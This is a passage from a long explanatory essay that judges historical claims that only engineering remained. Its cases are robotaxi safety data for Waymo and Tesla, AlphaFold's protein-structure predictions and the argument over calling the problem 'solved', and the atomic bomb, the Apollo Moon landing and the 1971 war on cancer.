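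| Type of crash | Fewer than human drivers | Reduction | Implied Waymo crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 841 | 82% | about 185 |
| Airbag deployed | 357 | 82% | about 80 |
| Serious injury or worse | 55 | 95% | about 3 |

Outsiders can check the crash counts because they draw on reports that companies must file with the federal government (Waymo, 2025). The estimate for human drivers depends more on Waymo's choices. An earlier edition of its online data hub used human crash rates on surface streets, which reveal little about freeways. The cars also keep to city roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

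Independent researchers have found a smaller but still large advantage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 through 2024. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Only in Austin did they crash more often than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo was new to Austin, so the sample was probably small. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is more skeptical, because crash data for autonomous cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers.

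By RAND's arithmetic, 161 million miles are enough to show a 20 percent improvement in injuries, and Waymo has driven 271 million. People driving that far at the 2013 rate would have about three deaths. Waymo's cars have been in at least two fatal crashes, although in both someone else ran into the Waymo. With two deaths, Waymo would need about 580 million miles to show that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. Waymo (2026) had reported 220 million miles through March, so the fleet was adding about 50 million a quarter and would need another year and a half, provided nobody else died. Even then, the comparison would be with all American roads, including the rural highways where Waymo hardly drives.

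### Tesla and the Chinese operators

Tesla is trying to build a car that can drive anywhere, using cameras but no lidar or detailed city maps. In 2024 it added "Supervised" to the name of the system it sells to car owners, who have to stay ready to take over. It began a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car to watch the road, and started removing these monitors from some cars in January 2026.

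One of these owners, David Moss, reported that at the end of 2025 his car drove 2,732 miles from Los Angeles to South Carolina without him taking over. The car steered, accelerated and braked, which was much more than the minivan did in 1995. But by the formula RAND used, a trip of that length without intervention shows with 95 percent confidence only that the car needs help less than once in about 900 miles. Even that estimate is favorable to the car, because owners whose cars made mistakes had less reason to publicize their trips.

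The large Chinese services resemble Waymo's more than Tesla's, because they use lidar and detailed maps and operate in limited areas. Baidu's Apollo Go reached 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, about as many as Waymo had provided each week that April. Pony.ai and WeRide also carry passengers without drivers in several Chinese cities, and WeRide does so in Abu Dhabi. Their success makes it less likely that Waymo's success depends on something specific to one company or to American streets. However, they publish much less about their crashes, so nobody can properly compare their safety with Waymo's.

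### The scores

Brin's five-year forecast period ended in September 2017. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, about three years late but within twice the forecast period, which ended in September 2022. Brin never promised a car that could drive itself on every road, so only Musk's forecast is scored on that harder aim.

| Claim and aim | No new science | On time | Same aim | Verdict |
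|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, 2012: the public can ride within five years, in mapped cities | Passes | Passes | Passes | Held |
| Musk, 2016: complete autonomy in under two years, if mapped cities count | Passes | Fails | Passes | Held in part |
| Musk, 2015: any road in any condition within two years | Fails | Fails | Fails | Failed |

A judge who regards learned prediction as a new method would lower Brin's verdict to "held in part". Musk's forecast for mapped cities missed its doubled deadline of June 2020 by only four months, and another company met the aim. His forecast for any road fails every test because nobody has reached that aim and the doubled deadline passed in 2019. If anyone reaches it later, the verdict could still rise to "held in part", as it did for Dostert. Musk was also wrong about which part would be difficult. He worried about city streets at 30 to 40 miles per hour,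 but in December 2026 Waymo's cars drive on those streets and stay off the freeways.

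## Protein folding: solved as prediction, open as explanation

In November 2020 AlphaFold, a program from the London AI laboratory DeepMind, predicted the shapes of most proteins in a blind test about as accurately as experiments can measure them. The organizers of the test called the protein-folding problem largely solved. Other biologists replied that it wasn't solved at all, but the two sides were mostly talking about different problems.

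### Three questions about one chain

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues. There are 20 kinds, and a gene specifies their order. Most chains fold into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The first shapes that researchers worked out, around 1960, surprised them. In Physics Today's *Deep learning opens up protein science's next frontiers*, the biophysicist Ken Dill describes the reaction as "Holy cow, there's no symmetries here". The shapes were irregular, but every copy of a given protein had the same one.

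Protein folding raises three questions: what shape a sequence takes, what steps the chain goes through to get there, and why it ends up in that shape rather than another. Answering the first does not necessarily answer the other two, just as harbor masters had tide tables centuries before Newton explained the tides.

The American biochemist Christian Anfinsen gave the best early evidence that the first question has an answer. Around 1960 he unfolded ribonuclease, an enzyme of 124 residues, using urea and a chemical that broke the four sulfur bridges in the chain. When he removed both, the enzyme refolded and worked again. Its eight sulfur-bearing residues can pair off in 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105 ways, so random pairing would have restored only about 1 percent of its activity, which is roughly what Anfinsen got when he let the bridges re-form with the chain still in urea. He concluded that the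 sequence alone determines the structure. He hypothesized that the chain settles into the shape with the lowest free energy, which depends on both the attractions between atoms and the disorder of the chain and the water around it.

In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein chain can't find its folded shape by trying every possible one. If each of 100 residues has only three possible positions, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. At ten trillion shapes a second, it would need more than 10²⁷ years to try them all, whereas many proteins fold in less than a second. Levinthal inferred that something guides the chain. Robert Zwanzig and two colleagues showed in 1992 that the guidance can be slight. If each wrong position has slightly higher energy than the right one, residues tend to settle into the right positions independently of the rest of the chain, and the calculated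 folding time becomes realistic. This explains how proteins in general can fold quickly, but not which route any particular protein takes.

### The blind test and its score

Researchers have run a test called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) every two years since 1994. The organizers collect sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have not yet made public. Teams predict the structures, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. About 100 teams from more than 20 countries took part in 2020, according to CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020).

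The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. An assessor lays the predicted chain over the measured one and finds the percentage of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter, about the width of a hydrogen atom.) The score is the average of the four:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈)/4

If the percentages are 60, 80, 95 and 100, the score is 335/4 = 83.75. A prediction can meet the wide limits by getting the overall shape right, but it must be precise to meet the narrowest. A model with every residue 1.5 ångströms out of place would score 75, while a score above 90 requires more than 60 percent of residues to be within one ångström. The score uses one atom per residue, so it doesn't measure whether the side chains, which do much of a protein's chemistry, point the right way.

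### Earlier announcements

In December 1999 IBM committed $100 million to Blue Gene, a computer that it hoped to build in about five years and use to simulate folding atom by atom. The plan assumed that the main obstacle was a shortage of computing power. The machines began arriving in 2004 and were for a time the fastest in the world, but the largest went to Livermore for nuclear weapons work, and simulation never became the usual way to predict a structure. It would be unfair to count this as a failed claim, because IBM had promised only a computer and some insight.

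Yang Zhang and Jeffrey Skolnick came closer to an engineering-only claim in their 2005 paper, *The protein structure prediction problem could be solved using the current PDB library*. The PDB, or Protein Data Bank, is the public archive of experimentally measured structures, and it then held just under 30,000. Zhang and Skolnick took 1,489 proteins of known structure, excluded their close relatives, and found a similar shape for each elsewhere in the archive. Their program turned these matches into full models with an average error of 2.25 ångströms. However, they had used each protein's known structure to find its match. They wrote that the field still needed an algorithm that could find the matches from the sequence alone.

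In 2008, the journal Science headlined a news story on the field "Problem Solved* (*Sort of)". But for the hardest CASP targets, which resemble no known structure, the best median score was still only about 40 in 2016. Zhang and Skolnick had shown that the archive contained the right shapes, but not how to pick them out.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018 and won, with a median of 58.9 on the hardest targets. It then rebuilt the program. AlphaFold 2, the version it entered in 2020, works as follows:

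1. The program searches databases for similar sequences, mostly from other species, and lines them up so that corresponding residues share a column. When two residues touch, a change in one often accompanies a compensating change in the other. For example, if a positively charged residue becomes negative, its negative partner may become positive. Columns that vary together therefore suggest which residues are close in space. The program can also use known structures of related proteins.
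2. It sets up two tables of numbers. One has a row for each related sequence, and the other has an entry for every pair of residues in the protein.
3. A network of 48 blocks refines both tables, using attention, the weighting method that Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced for translation. To update the entry for residues *i* and *j*, it draws on the entries for *i* and *k* and for *k* and *j*, for every third residue *k*. This suits the geometry: if *i* and *j* are each within 5 ångströms of *k*, they can't be more than 10 apart.
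4. A second network converts the tables into positions. All residues start as separate rigid pieces at the same point, and the network shifts and turns them into place and sets the angles of the side chains.
5. The program feeds the result back in and repeats the process three times.
6. It gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well that part of the model would agree with an experiment.

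DeepMind trained the networks on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank. The program calculates physical forces only in an optional last step that removes small clashes between atoms. Its intermediate models aren't meant to show the stages a real chain passes through as it folds.

In the 2020 test, AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT of 92.4 over all targets and 87.0 on the hardest. CASP reported that about two thirds of AlphaFold 2's models scored above 90, a level at which their differences from the experimental structures are about as large as experimental errors.

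### What the organizers said

Andriy Kryshtafovych, one of CASP's organizers, said in its press release that "the problem has been largely solved for single proteins". John Moult, CASP's co-founder, was a little vaguer in Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*, saying that "in some sense the problem is solved." But the organizers noted that the targets were single proteins or parts of them, and Kryshtafovych named complexes, in which several proteins work together, as the next task.

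DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaFold* (2020), was less restrained. Its title called the program "a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology". The text defined the protein folding problem as finding what shapes proteins fold into, which is only the first of the three questions. In CASP's press release, Janet Thornton, a biologist who had no part in the test or the program, mixed up the questions by describing the mystery as "how proteins fold" and then praising the achievement of solving it.

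### The dispute over the word "solved"

Four structural biologists objected in a letter to Science in February 2022. They argued that AlphaFold's average error of about one ångström made it only as accurate as experiments with a resolution of 4 ångströms or worse, and was too large for studying chemical mechanisms or designing drugs. They also thought that solving the problem should mean deriving structures from physics and chemistry, though they acknowledged that others would accept any method that predicts accurately.

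The crystallographer John Helliwell answered them that month in *The protein folding problem is solved. But the debate continues*. He tested AlphaFold's model of an enzyme he had studied for his doctorate in the 1970s. After he adjusted the model to fit X-ray data with a resolution of 2 ångströms, it fit as well as an experimental structure normally would. He estimated that such a model would have saved him about a year. This is good evidence that predictions make excellent starting points, but weak evidence that they are accurate, because the adjustment moves atoms toward the data. The enzyme's structure had also been public since the 1990s, so AlphaFold had probably trained on it.

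Tom Terwilliger and colleagues made a better comparison in 2023. AlphaFold's predictions typically differed from the experimental structure by 1.0 ångström, while two experimental structures of the same protein in different crystals typically differed by 0.6. So the letter was right that AlphaFold hadn't quite matched experiment, but the gap is small enough that "largely solved" seems fair.

Other objections concern proteins for which a single accurate shape is the wrong answer, or only part of it:

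- **Disordered proteins.** Roughly a third of the residues in human proteins belong to stretches with no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 usually gives these low confidence, which is a useful warning but not a description of how they move.
- **Multiple shapes.** Many proteins switch between shapes as they work, often when another molecule binds to them. AlphaFold 2 generally returns one.
- **Mutations.** Changing one residue barely changes the set of related sequences, so the program may return almost the same structure even when the change stops the real protein from folding.

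One reply is that these are new problems, not unfinished parts of the old one. Agard, Bowman and colleagues (2022), in *Solution of the protein structure prediction problem at last*, declared structure prediction solved and listed disordered proteins among the "new frontiers". That is reasonable if the aim was always to predict one shape per sequence, which is what CASP had measured since 1994. In *Protein folding and related problems remain unsolved despite AlphaFold’s advance*, Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, agrees that AlphaFold made a tremendous advance in predicting a protein's dominant structure but says that how proteins reach that structure is still unknown. These claims don't contradict each other, so both could be right.

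### AlphaFold 3 and the later tests

Predictions for complexes improved greatly in the 2022 test, mostly through methods built around AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published in May 2024, extended prediction to proteins bound to DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. It starts from a random cloud of atoms and removes the randomness step by step, as image generators do with pixels, instead of placing rigid residues as AlphaFold 2 did. This change made the model more general but also caused it to sometimes predict spirals in stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. Its developers reduced the problem by training it partly on predictions from an earlier AlphaFold, which showed such stretches as loose strands.

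In the 2024 round, CASP16, predictors got the overall fold of every target right, and *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* calls that part of the problem "nearly solved". They did worse on protein complexes. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found that more than 30 percent of the targets were highly challenging, especially antibodies bound to their antigens, and that each team got only about a quarter of these right. For RNA and DNA, CASP (2026) reports that deep learning was usually no better than older methods, and that both failed badly when no similar structure was known. The organizers saw signs of a "performance plateau" and designed the 2026 round, CASP17, around the remaining weaknesses.

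CASP17's results came out at a conference in Rome at the end of November 2026. A team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places, including those for single proteins and immune complexes, according to Xinhua. Its system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best of their candidate structures. The rankings don't show how close the predictions came to the experimental structures, so they don't settle whether the plateau has ended. Still, selecting among existing programs seems more like refinement than a new principle.

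### Structure and drug discovery

DeepMind and CASP both expected large benefits for medicine. The chemist Derek Lowe argues in Chemistry World's *Protein structure prediction is a hard problem, but even harder ones remain* that a missing structure is rarely what holds up a new drug. Most candidates fail later, because they don't help patients or because they harm them. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives the US Food and Drug Administration's rough pass rates for the three phases of human trials: 70 percent, 33 percent, and 25 to 30 percent. At those rates, only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter trials get through all three phases. A perfect structure for every protein would speed up the work before the first phase, but wouldn't show whether blocking a given protein cures a disease.

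The record so far is consistent with Lowe's view. No AI-discovered or AI-designed drug had full US approval by October 2026. The closest, zasocitinib, awaits a decision in early 2027. Its discoverers used physics-based simulation along with machine learning, so its success would be only weak evidence of AlphaFold's usefulness. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that AI drugs have done better than others in the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, but that the advantage may not last. One prominent candidate, for the nerve disease ALS, failed in an early trial.

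Isomorphic Labs has the closest connection to AlphaFold. On 17 November it announced $5 billion in new funding and reported good results in laboratory work on cancer and immune disease, but its first drugs had yet to enter human trials (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). In February it had announced that its newer design system more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test of how small molecules bind to proteins. This result is the best reply to Lowe, because a chemist designing a drug needs to know how the molecule binds as well as the protein's shape. But it improves the early part of the work, and drug trials take years, so it is too soon to expect much evidence from patients.

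### Prediction without explanation

Biologists had generally expected that the ability to predict protein structures would come from understanding how proteins fold. AlphaFold 2 instead used a trained neural network. As in machine translation, the network produced the answers but did little to advance the theory.

Biologists understand part of how proteins fold. They know that oily residues tend to gather inside a protein, away from water, and that hydrogen bonds hold its spirals and sheets together. In 2003 David Baker's group used a computer model of such forces to design a protein with a fold unknown in nature, and the real molecule took the intended shape. In 2011 researchers at D. E. Shaw Research simulated the folding of 12 small proteins atom by atom. Most followed one main route, and the parts that formed first were those most stable on their own. But these proteins had at most 80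 residues and folded unusually fast. For most larger proteins, nobody can compute the route or derive the final shape reliably from the forces.

AlphaFold 2 may have learned some of the physics of folding. In 2022, James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov gave it candidate structures but no related sequences, and its confidence scores ranked the candidates well. They took this as evidence that it had learned an approximate energy function, which is roughly what Anfinsen's hypothesis requires. If they are right, the network contains part of the explanation, but nobody can yet write it down as a theory of folding.

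General AI models can now predict structures too, apparently with even more help from stored examples. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents did fairly well with access to sequence and structure databases and much worse without them. The agents were barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts. Ouyang's *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* reaches a similar conclusion from tests of Anthropic's Mythos.

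The lack of an explanation matters little for predicting the shape of an ordinary protein, but it matters more for proteins with few known relatives, such as those from viruses, because prediction methods have few similar examples to draw on. CASP lists these proteins among the critical weaknesses of current methods. A method that worked from physical forces alone would have no special difficulty with them.

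### Scoring the declaration

The 2020 declaration accompanied a result, so the test about the aim is the only one of the three that applies. Zhang and Skolnick's 2005 claim was about future work, but they gave no date.

| Claim | No new science | On time | Same aim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Skolnick, 2005: the existing archive is enough to predict structures | Fails | No date | Passes | Held in part |
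| CASP and DeepMind, 2020: what shape a single protein takes | Does not apply | Does not apply | Passes | Held |
| The 2020 declaration, taken to cover how the chain folds | Does not apply | Does not apply | Fails | Failed |
| The 2020 declaration, taken to cover why it takes that shape | Does not apply | Does not apply | Fails | Failed |

People who repeated the news were mainly responsible for the two failures. The organizers limited their claim to structures, and DeepMind did the same in its text, though not in its title. But Harvard Medicine (2024) quotes a Scientific American headline, "One of the biggest problems in biology has finally been solved", and few readers would have guessed that it referred to only one of three questions.

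Zhang and Skolnick's claim was closer to right than the verdict on it suggests. OpenFold, an open copy of AlphaFold 2, lost little accuracy when its developers trained it on only about 10,000 protein chains. The archive of 2005 may therefore have held enough structures, although OpenFold also used far more related sequences than anyone had then. A lenient judge could say that AlphaFold 2 was the algorithm they had asked for. The claim fails the test on new science because AlphaFold 2 doesn't use their proposed method of looking for a match in the archive and can predict a shape with no similar structure to copy.

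## The atomic bomb, the Moon landing and the war on cancer

In January 1971 President Richard Nixon told Congress that the "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon" should turn to conquering cancer. Campaigners for cancer research had used the comparison for several years. They expected a third success because the US government had twice set an enormous technical goal, paid for it and reached it. But the builders of the bomb found halfway through that they lacked some of the science they needed, while NASA already had nearly all of the science for a Moon landing. Cancer researchers in 1971 did not yet know what makes a cell cancerous.

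### The change of plan at Los Alamos

When the Los Alamos laboratory opened in New Mexico in 1943, physicists knew that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons that can split further nuclei. Enrico Fermi had demonstrated a controlled chain reaction in Chicago the previous December. The remaining work looked like engineering. According to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, the task was to design a bomb before factories could deliver enough uranium-235 or plutonium, which the planners expected within about two years.

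The laboratory put most of its effort into a design that seemed simple and practical, and intended to use it with both uranium and plutonium. In the summer of 1944, measurements on plutonium from an experimental reactor showed that it contained a second form of the element and would not work in the design. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that this might happen, but nobody could measure the problem until a reactor had made some plutonium. On 17 July the laboratory gave up the plutonium version. The only alternative was a method that a few people had been studying at low priority. It "looked like a long shot", according to the Department of Energy's history of the project.

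J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, had considered resigning that spring, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *"Fat Man" Atomic Bomb*. He reorganized the laboratory around the alternative method. Without that method, the plutonium from the new reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, would have been useless in the war. In August General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, gave the army a new timetable, with a uranium bomb due by 1 August 1945 and plutonium weapons due in the second quarter of that year if the experiments went well. The first plutonium device exploded in a test on 16 July 1945, about two weeks late. In August the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki, which together killed more than 100,000 people.

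The Manhattan Project is poor evidence that money and organization are enough once the basic physics is known. It succeeded partly because the original design still worked with uranium, somebody had already begun work on an alternative for plutonium, and a laboratory measurement revealed the problem with plutonium a year before the deadline.

### "No invention or breakthrough"

The Moon landing is a much better example of a case where the claim that only engineering remained proved true. In October 1960 George Low, who ran human spaceflight at NASA headquarters, formed a small group to work out how to land people on the Moon. In its report of 7 February 1961, reprinted in NASA's *Project Apollo*, the group concluded that "no invention or breakthrough is believed to be required" for a safe flight. It thought the first landing could take place between 1968 and 1971, at an average cost of about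 $700 million a year for ten years.

Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969, so the schedule set by Low's group was right. A few months after the group's study, NASA's *A Feasible Approach for an Early Manned Lunar Landing* had planned a first attempt for 1967, which proved too early. Apollo cost about $25 billion, three and a half times the $7 billion that Low's group expected, although the $25 billion paid for six landings and the group had estimated only the cost of the capability for a first one.

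Low's group named several unknowns that could change the design, and listed the flights and experiments that should resolve them. It expected to have the basic information within three to five years, which proved only slightly optimistic.

| Unknown in February 1961 | Why it mattered | What settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Weightlessness | No American had been weightless for more than a minute, and long flights might need artificial gravity | Two astronauts spent nearly 14 days in orbit on Gemini 7 in December 1965 |
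| Radiation | Heavy shielding might make the spacecraft too heavy | Satellites measured it, and doses on short flights proved low |
| The Moon's surface | Nobody could finish the landing gear without knowing what it would stand on | The robot Surveyor 1 landed in June 1966 and did not sink |
| Heat on return | A craft coming back from the Moon has twice the kinetic energy of one returning from low orbit | Test capsules flew at such speeds in 1964 and 1965, and an unoccupied Apollo craft in 1967 |

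Avoiding dangerous radiation also took some luck. A solar storm in August 1972 could have made astronauts on the Moon seriously ill, but it came between the last two Apollo flights.

None of the unknowns concerned the laws of motion or heat. For example, engineers knew before the first return from the Moon that the spacecraft would have twice the kinetic energy of one returning from low orbit, because escape speed from the Earth is √2 times the speed of a low orbit and kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. They had not measured how much of that energy would reach the spacecraft as heat.

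The method of getting to the Moon did change. Low's group considered assembling the mission in Earth orbit from six or seven rocket launches, or building a giant rocket called Nova that could fly there directly. NASA did neither. In an October 1961 report for NASA, the engineer John Houbolt and his colleagues argued for leaving the craft that would bring the crew home in orbit around the Moon, while a small lander went down and came back. The saving follows from the rocket equation, which was more than fifty years old:

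starting mass / final mass = e^(change of speed / exhaust speed)

Landing from lunar orbit and returning to it takes a total speed change of about 4 kilometers per second, and the engines' exhaust leaves at about 3. The ratio of starting mass to final mass is therefore e^(4/3), or about 3.8, so every ton that makes the round trip needs about 2.8 tons of propellant. The craft that Apollo left in orbit weighed more than 15 tons. Taking it to the surface and back would have required over 40 tons of extra propellant, nearly as much as the Saturn V rocket could send to the Moon in total.

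In July 1962, NASA announced that its Moon landing would rely on two spacecraft meeting in lunar orbit. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the spacecraft, President Kennedy's science advisers were already apprehensive about the plan and pressed the agency to reconsider. A meeting a quarter of a million miles from Earth was risky, because nobody had yet joined two spacecraft anywhere. But the plan rearranged known operations and didn't need a new principle.

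Low's group had also not foreseen some problems. The big F-1 engine, already in development in 1961, sometimes destroyed itself because its flame became unstable. No theory was good enough to predict the cure, so engineers set off small explosives inside running engines and changed the injector until the flame recovered by itself. This took years and about 2,000 full-scale tests. It was hard engineering, done partly by trial and error, but the engine's basic principle stayed the same.

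### Garb, Farber and the advertisement

*Cancer Crusade* (Rettig, 1977) traces the campaign for a Moon shot against cancer to Mary Lasker, a philanthropist who had lobbied for medical research for decades. In 1968 she read *Cure for Cancer: A National Goal* by Solomon Garb, a physician, and sent copies to her friends. Garb argued that researchers had found enough scientific leads and should now exploit them. He wanted the government to make a cure a national goal, as it had with putting a man into orbit, and he thought the space program had shown that money could buy scientific talent.

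A committee formed by Lasker, Garb and others bought a full page in the New York Times on 9 December 1969, with the headline "MR. NIXON: YOU CAN CURE CANCER." The advertisement suggested aiming for a cure by 1976, the country's 200th birthday. Its engineering-only claim, as clear as any in fusion or machine translation, came from Sidney Farber, a former president of the American Cancer Society. He believed that a cure was very close and said "We lack only the will and the kind of money and comprehensive planning" that had gone into the Moon landing.

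Farber had reasons for his optimism. In the late 1940s he had produced the first remissions in children with acute leukemia, using a drug that blocks a vitamin their cancer cells need. The remissions were short, but by the late 1960s doctors at St. Jude hospital in Memphis were combining several drugs with radiation and curing about half of their young patients. Norman Sharpless, a later director of the National Cancer Institute, suggested in a lecture that the success of antibiotics had also encouraged people to expect a cure within five to ten years. But antibiotics attack bacteria, which differ from human cells in many ways, while cancer cells are themselves human cells.

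In the summer of 1970 both houses of Congress unanimously adopted a resolution calling for the conquest of cancer by 1976. Rettig remarks that nobody in Congress, the cancer organizations or the scientific community called this preposterous. A panel of doctors and prominent citizens then advised the Senate to create an independent cancer agency, citing the government's past success with such agencies in major scientific projects. Robert Sweek, the panel's staff director, had come from a nuclear reactor program and wanted a master plan for the research. The scientists on the panel resisted, and its report recommended both central planning and generous grants for independent research.

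Nixon signed the National Cancer Act on 23 December 1971 and promised "whatever is necessary" to conquer the disease, as PBS (2011) recalled. The law gave the National Cancer Institute more money and independence but kept it inside the National Institutes of Health. It did not set a date for a cure. Two weeks before the signing, Benno Schmidt, the investor who had chaired the Senate's panel, warned against arousing "false hopes" in a speech reprinted in The Cancer Letter's *Cancer reflects on progress*. The promise to cure cancer by 1976 came from the campaign that produced the Act, so it would be unfair to attribute it to the Act itself.

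### Spiegelman's objection

Most biomedical scientists opposed the campaign's plans, according to Rettig. Many feared that a separate cancer agency would break up the National Institutes of Health. Sol Spiegelman, who directed Columbia University's Institute of Cancer Research, had a more basic objection. He compared the effort to "trying to land a man on the moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity", according to the history website Bunk.

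The discoveries of the following decades support Spiegelman. In 1971 one leading theory was that viruses caused many human cancers, as they do in chickens and mice. Viruses do cause some, including nearly all cervical cancers, but not most. In 1976 Harold Varmus, Michael Bishop and their colleagues found that the tumor-causing gene in a chicken virus has a close relative in the DNA of healthy birds. The virus had picked up the gene from its hosts. Such genes normally help to control a cell's growth, but when a mutation makes one overactive it becomes an oncogene, a gene that drives cancer. Bishop (2003), in *What Causes Cancer*, also describes suppressor and repair genes, whose loss allows further mutations to build up. This account of cancer as damage to a cell's own genes is the closest thing the field has to Newton's laws, though it is much less useful for prediction, and it came after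 the Act.

Researchers then found that tumors vary far more than the phrase "a cure for cancer" implies. Two tumors in the same organ can have different mutations, and so can two parts of one tumor. In 2012 a London group sampled several parts of each kidney cancer it studied and found that about two thirds of the mutations were missing from at least one part. This variety helps tumors survive treatment. If a tumor has a billion cells and one in a million resists a drug, about a thousand cells survive and the tumor grows back. If resistance to a second drug is equally rare and independent of the first, only one cell in a trillion resists both, so the two drugs together will probably kill the whole tumor. Doctors were already using this reasoning to treat childhood leukemia in the 1960s. It works less well for most adult cancers because they may have many more cells, and one mutation can protect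 a cell against several drugs.

The third discovery concerned the immune system. Immune cells carry proteins called checkpoints, which stop the cells from attacking healthy tissue, and some tumors survive by triggering these proteins. In 1996 James Allison's group cured mice of tumors by blocking one of the proteins. American patients got the first drug that works this way in 2011, forty years after the Act. Craig Thompson, then head of the cancer center Memorial Sloan Kettering, said that NASA had all the physics it needed when it planned Apollo, whereas cancer researchers still didn't understand all of the basic science.

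### What happened to the death rate

About 318,000 Americans died of cancer in 1968. *Provisional Data* (Tsai, 2026) gives an early estimate of 622,832 for 2025. Comparing these totals is misleading because the population has grown and become much older. The age-adjusted death rate, which corrects for both, was about 199 per 100,000 people when Nixon signed the Act and rose to 215 in 1991. It then fell 34 percent by 2023, according to the American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026). That left it at about 142, 29 percent below its 1971 level.

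The share of cancer patients who live at least five years after diagnosis rose from 49 percent in the mid-1970s to 70 percent, according to the Cancer Research Institute's *Cancer in 2026* (2026). This is a weaker measure of progress than the death rate, because it can rise when a scan finds a tumor three years earlier, even if the patient dies on the same day they would have died anyway.

Most of the fall in deaths did not come from cures. *Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts, 1975-2020* (Goddard, Feuer and colleagues, 2024) used computer models of the US population to estimate how many people would have died of five common cancers if medicine and smoking habits had not improved. It compared this number with the deaths in the models when they included better treatment, and then when they also included prevention and screening.

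| Cancer | Deaths averted, 1975–2020 | By prevention or screening | By treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 3,450,000 | 98% | 2% |
| Breast | 1,030,000 | 25% | 75% |
| Colorectal | 940,000 | 79% | 21% |
| Prostate | 360,000 | 56% | 44% |
| Cervical | 160,000 | 100% | Negligible |
| All five | 5,940,000 | 80% | 20% |

Less smoking accounts for 57 percent of the deaths averted in these five cancers and screening for about 23 percent. Excluding lung cancer, treatment and screening contributed almost equally. The estimate probably understates what treatment achieved overall, because these cancers cause only 42 percent of cancer deaths and don't include childhood leukemia, where drugs have been most effective. The models also counted lung cancer treatment only from 2014. The American Cancer Society's figure, 4.8 million deaths averted since 1991 for all cancers, is lower mainly because it starts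 later and assumes the death rate would otherwise have stayed at its peak.

The US Surgeon General published his report on smoking and lung cancer in 1964, seven years before the Act, so Garb was right that the country already had knowledge it wasn't using. But he had promised a cure, and the knowledge that saved the most lives was about preventing cancer.

Hopes of a general cure have persisted. In 2015 Gary Gilliland, who ran the Seattle cancer center Fred Hutch, said it was plausible that there would be "curative therapies for most if not all human cancers" within ten years, according to the center's *Nixon's War on Cancer* (2016). The American Cancer Society expected about 626,000 Americans to die of cancer in 2026.

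### The scores

The table applies the tests of new science, time and aim to all three projects. The bomb was secret and Low's report was for internal use, so only the cancer campaign made its claim in public. The other two are still useful comparisons, because both set out an aim and a date before the work was done.

| Claim | No new science | On time | Same aim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 1943: bombs from uranium and plutonium in about two years | Fails | Passes | Passes | Held in part |
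| Low's group, 1961: a Moon landing between 1968 and 1971 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Held |
| Farber and the advertisement, 1969: a cure for cancer by 1976 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Failed |

The Los Alamos plan would count as having held if we judged only the uranium bomb, which kept its original design. The Moon landing would drop to "held in part" if we treated Low's budget as part of the promise. The verdict on cancer is the least doubtful, because the death rate was still rising in 1983, when twice the stated time had passed. Farber's claim would have held up much better if it had covered only childhood leukemia, the disease he knew best. About 90 percent of children with its most common form now survive, and most of the drugs used to treat them were already available when the advertisement appeared.

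### What a planner could have checked in 1971

A planner could have tested the comparison with Apollo by asking the National Cancer Institute for a document like Low's, which listed the unknowns and gave a date for resolving each. The institute had tried to produce something similar. In 1964 Carl Baker, who later became its director, and two colleagues adapted engineers' production-scheduling charts to research on leukemia viruses. The charts set out the steps and priorities, but Rettig notes that they could not include tight completion times because the research was too uncertain. Nobody could say when a laboratory would find the cause of leukemia, whereas Low's group had been able to name the year in which a probe would test the Moon's surface.

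In fiscal year 1971 the institute spent $31.2 million on contracts for virus research, compared with $23.8 million for chemotherapy. The virus program was started to find out whether viruses cause cancer in people. So the institute was spending two fifths of its contract money on a question about causes while Garb was urging researchers to use what they already knew.

The planner could also have asked what could be calculated in advance. Houbolt could work out the weight of a lunar mission on paper because the governing laws were known. Chemists had no such way to predict whether a compound would destroy a tumor and spare the patient, so the institute had to test compounds on animals and then on people, without knowing how well the animal results predicted the human ones.

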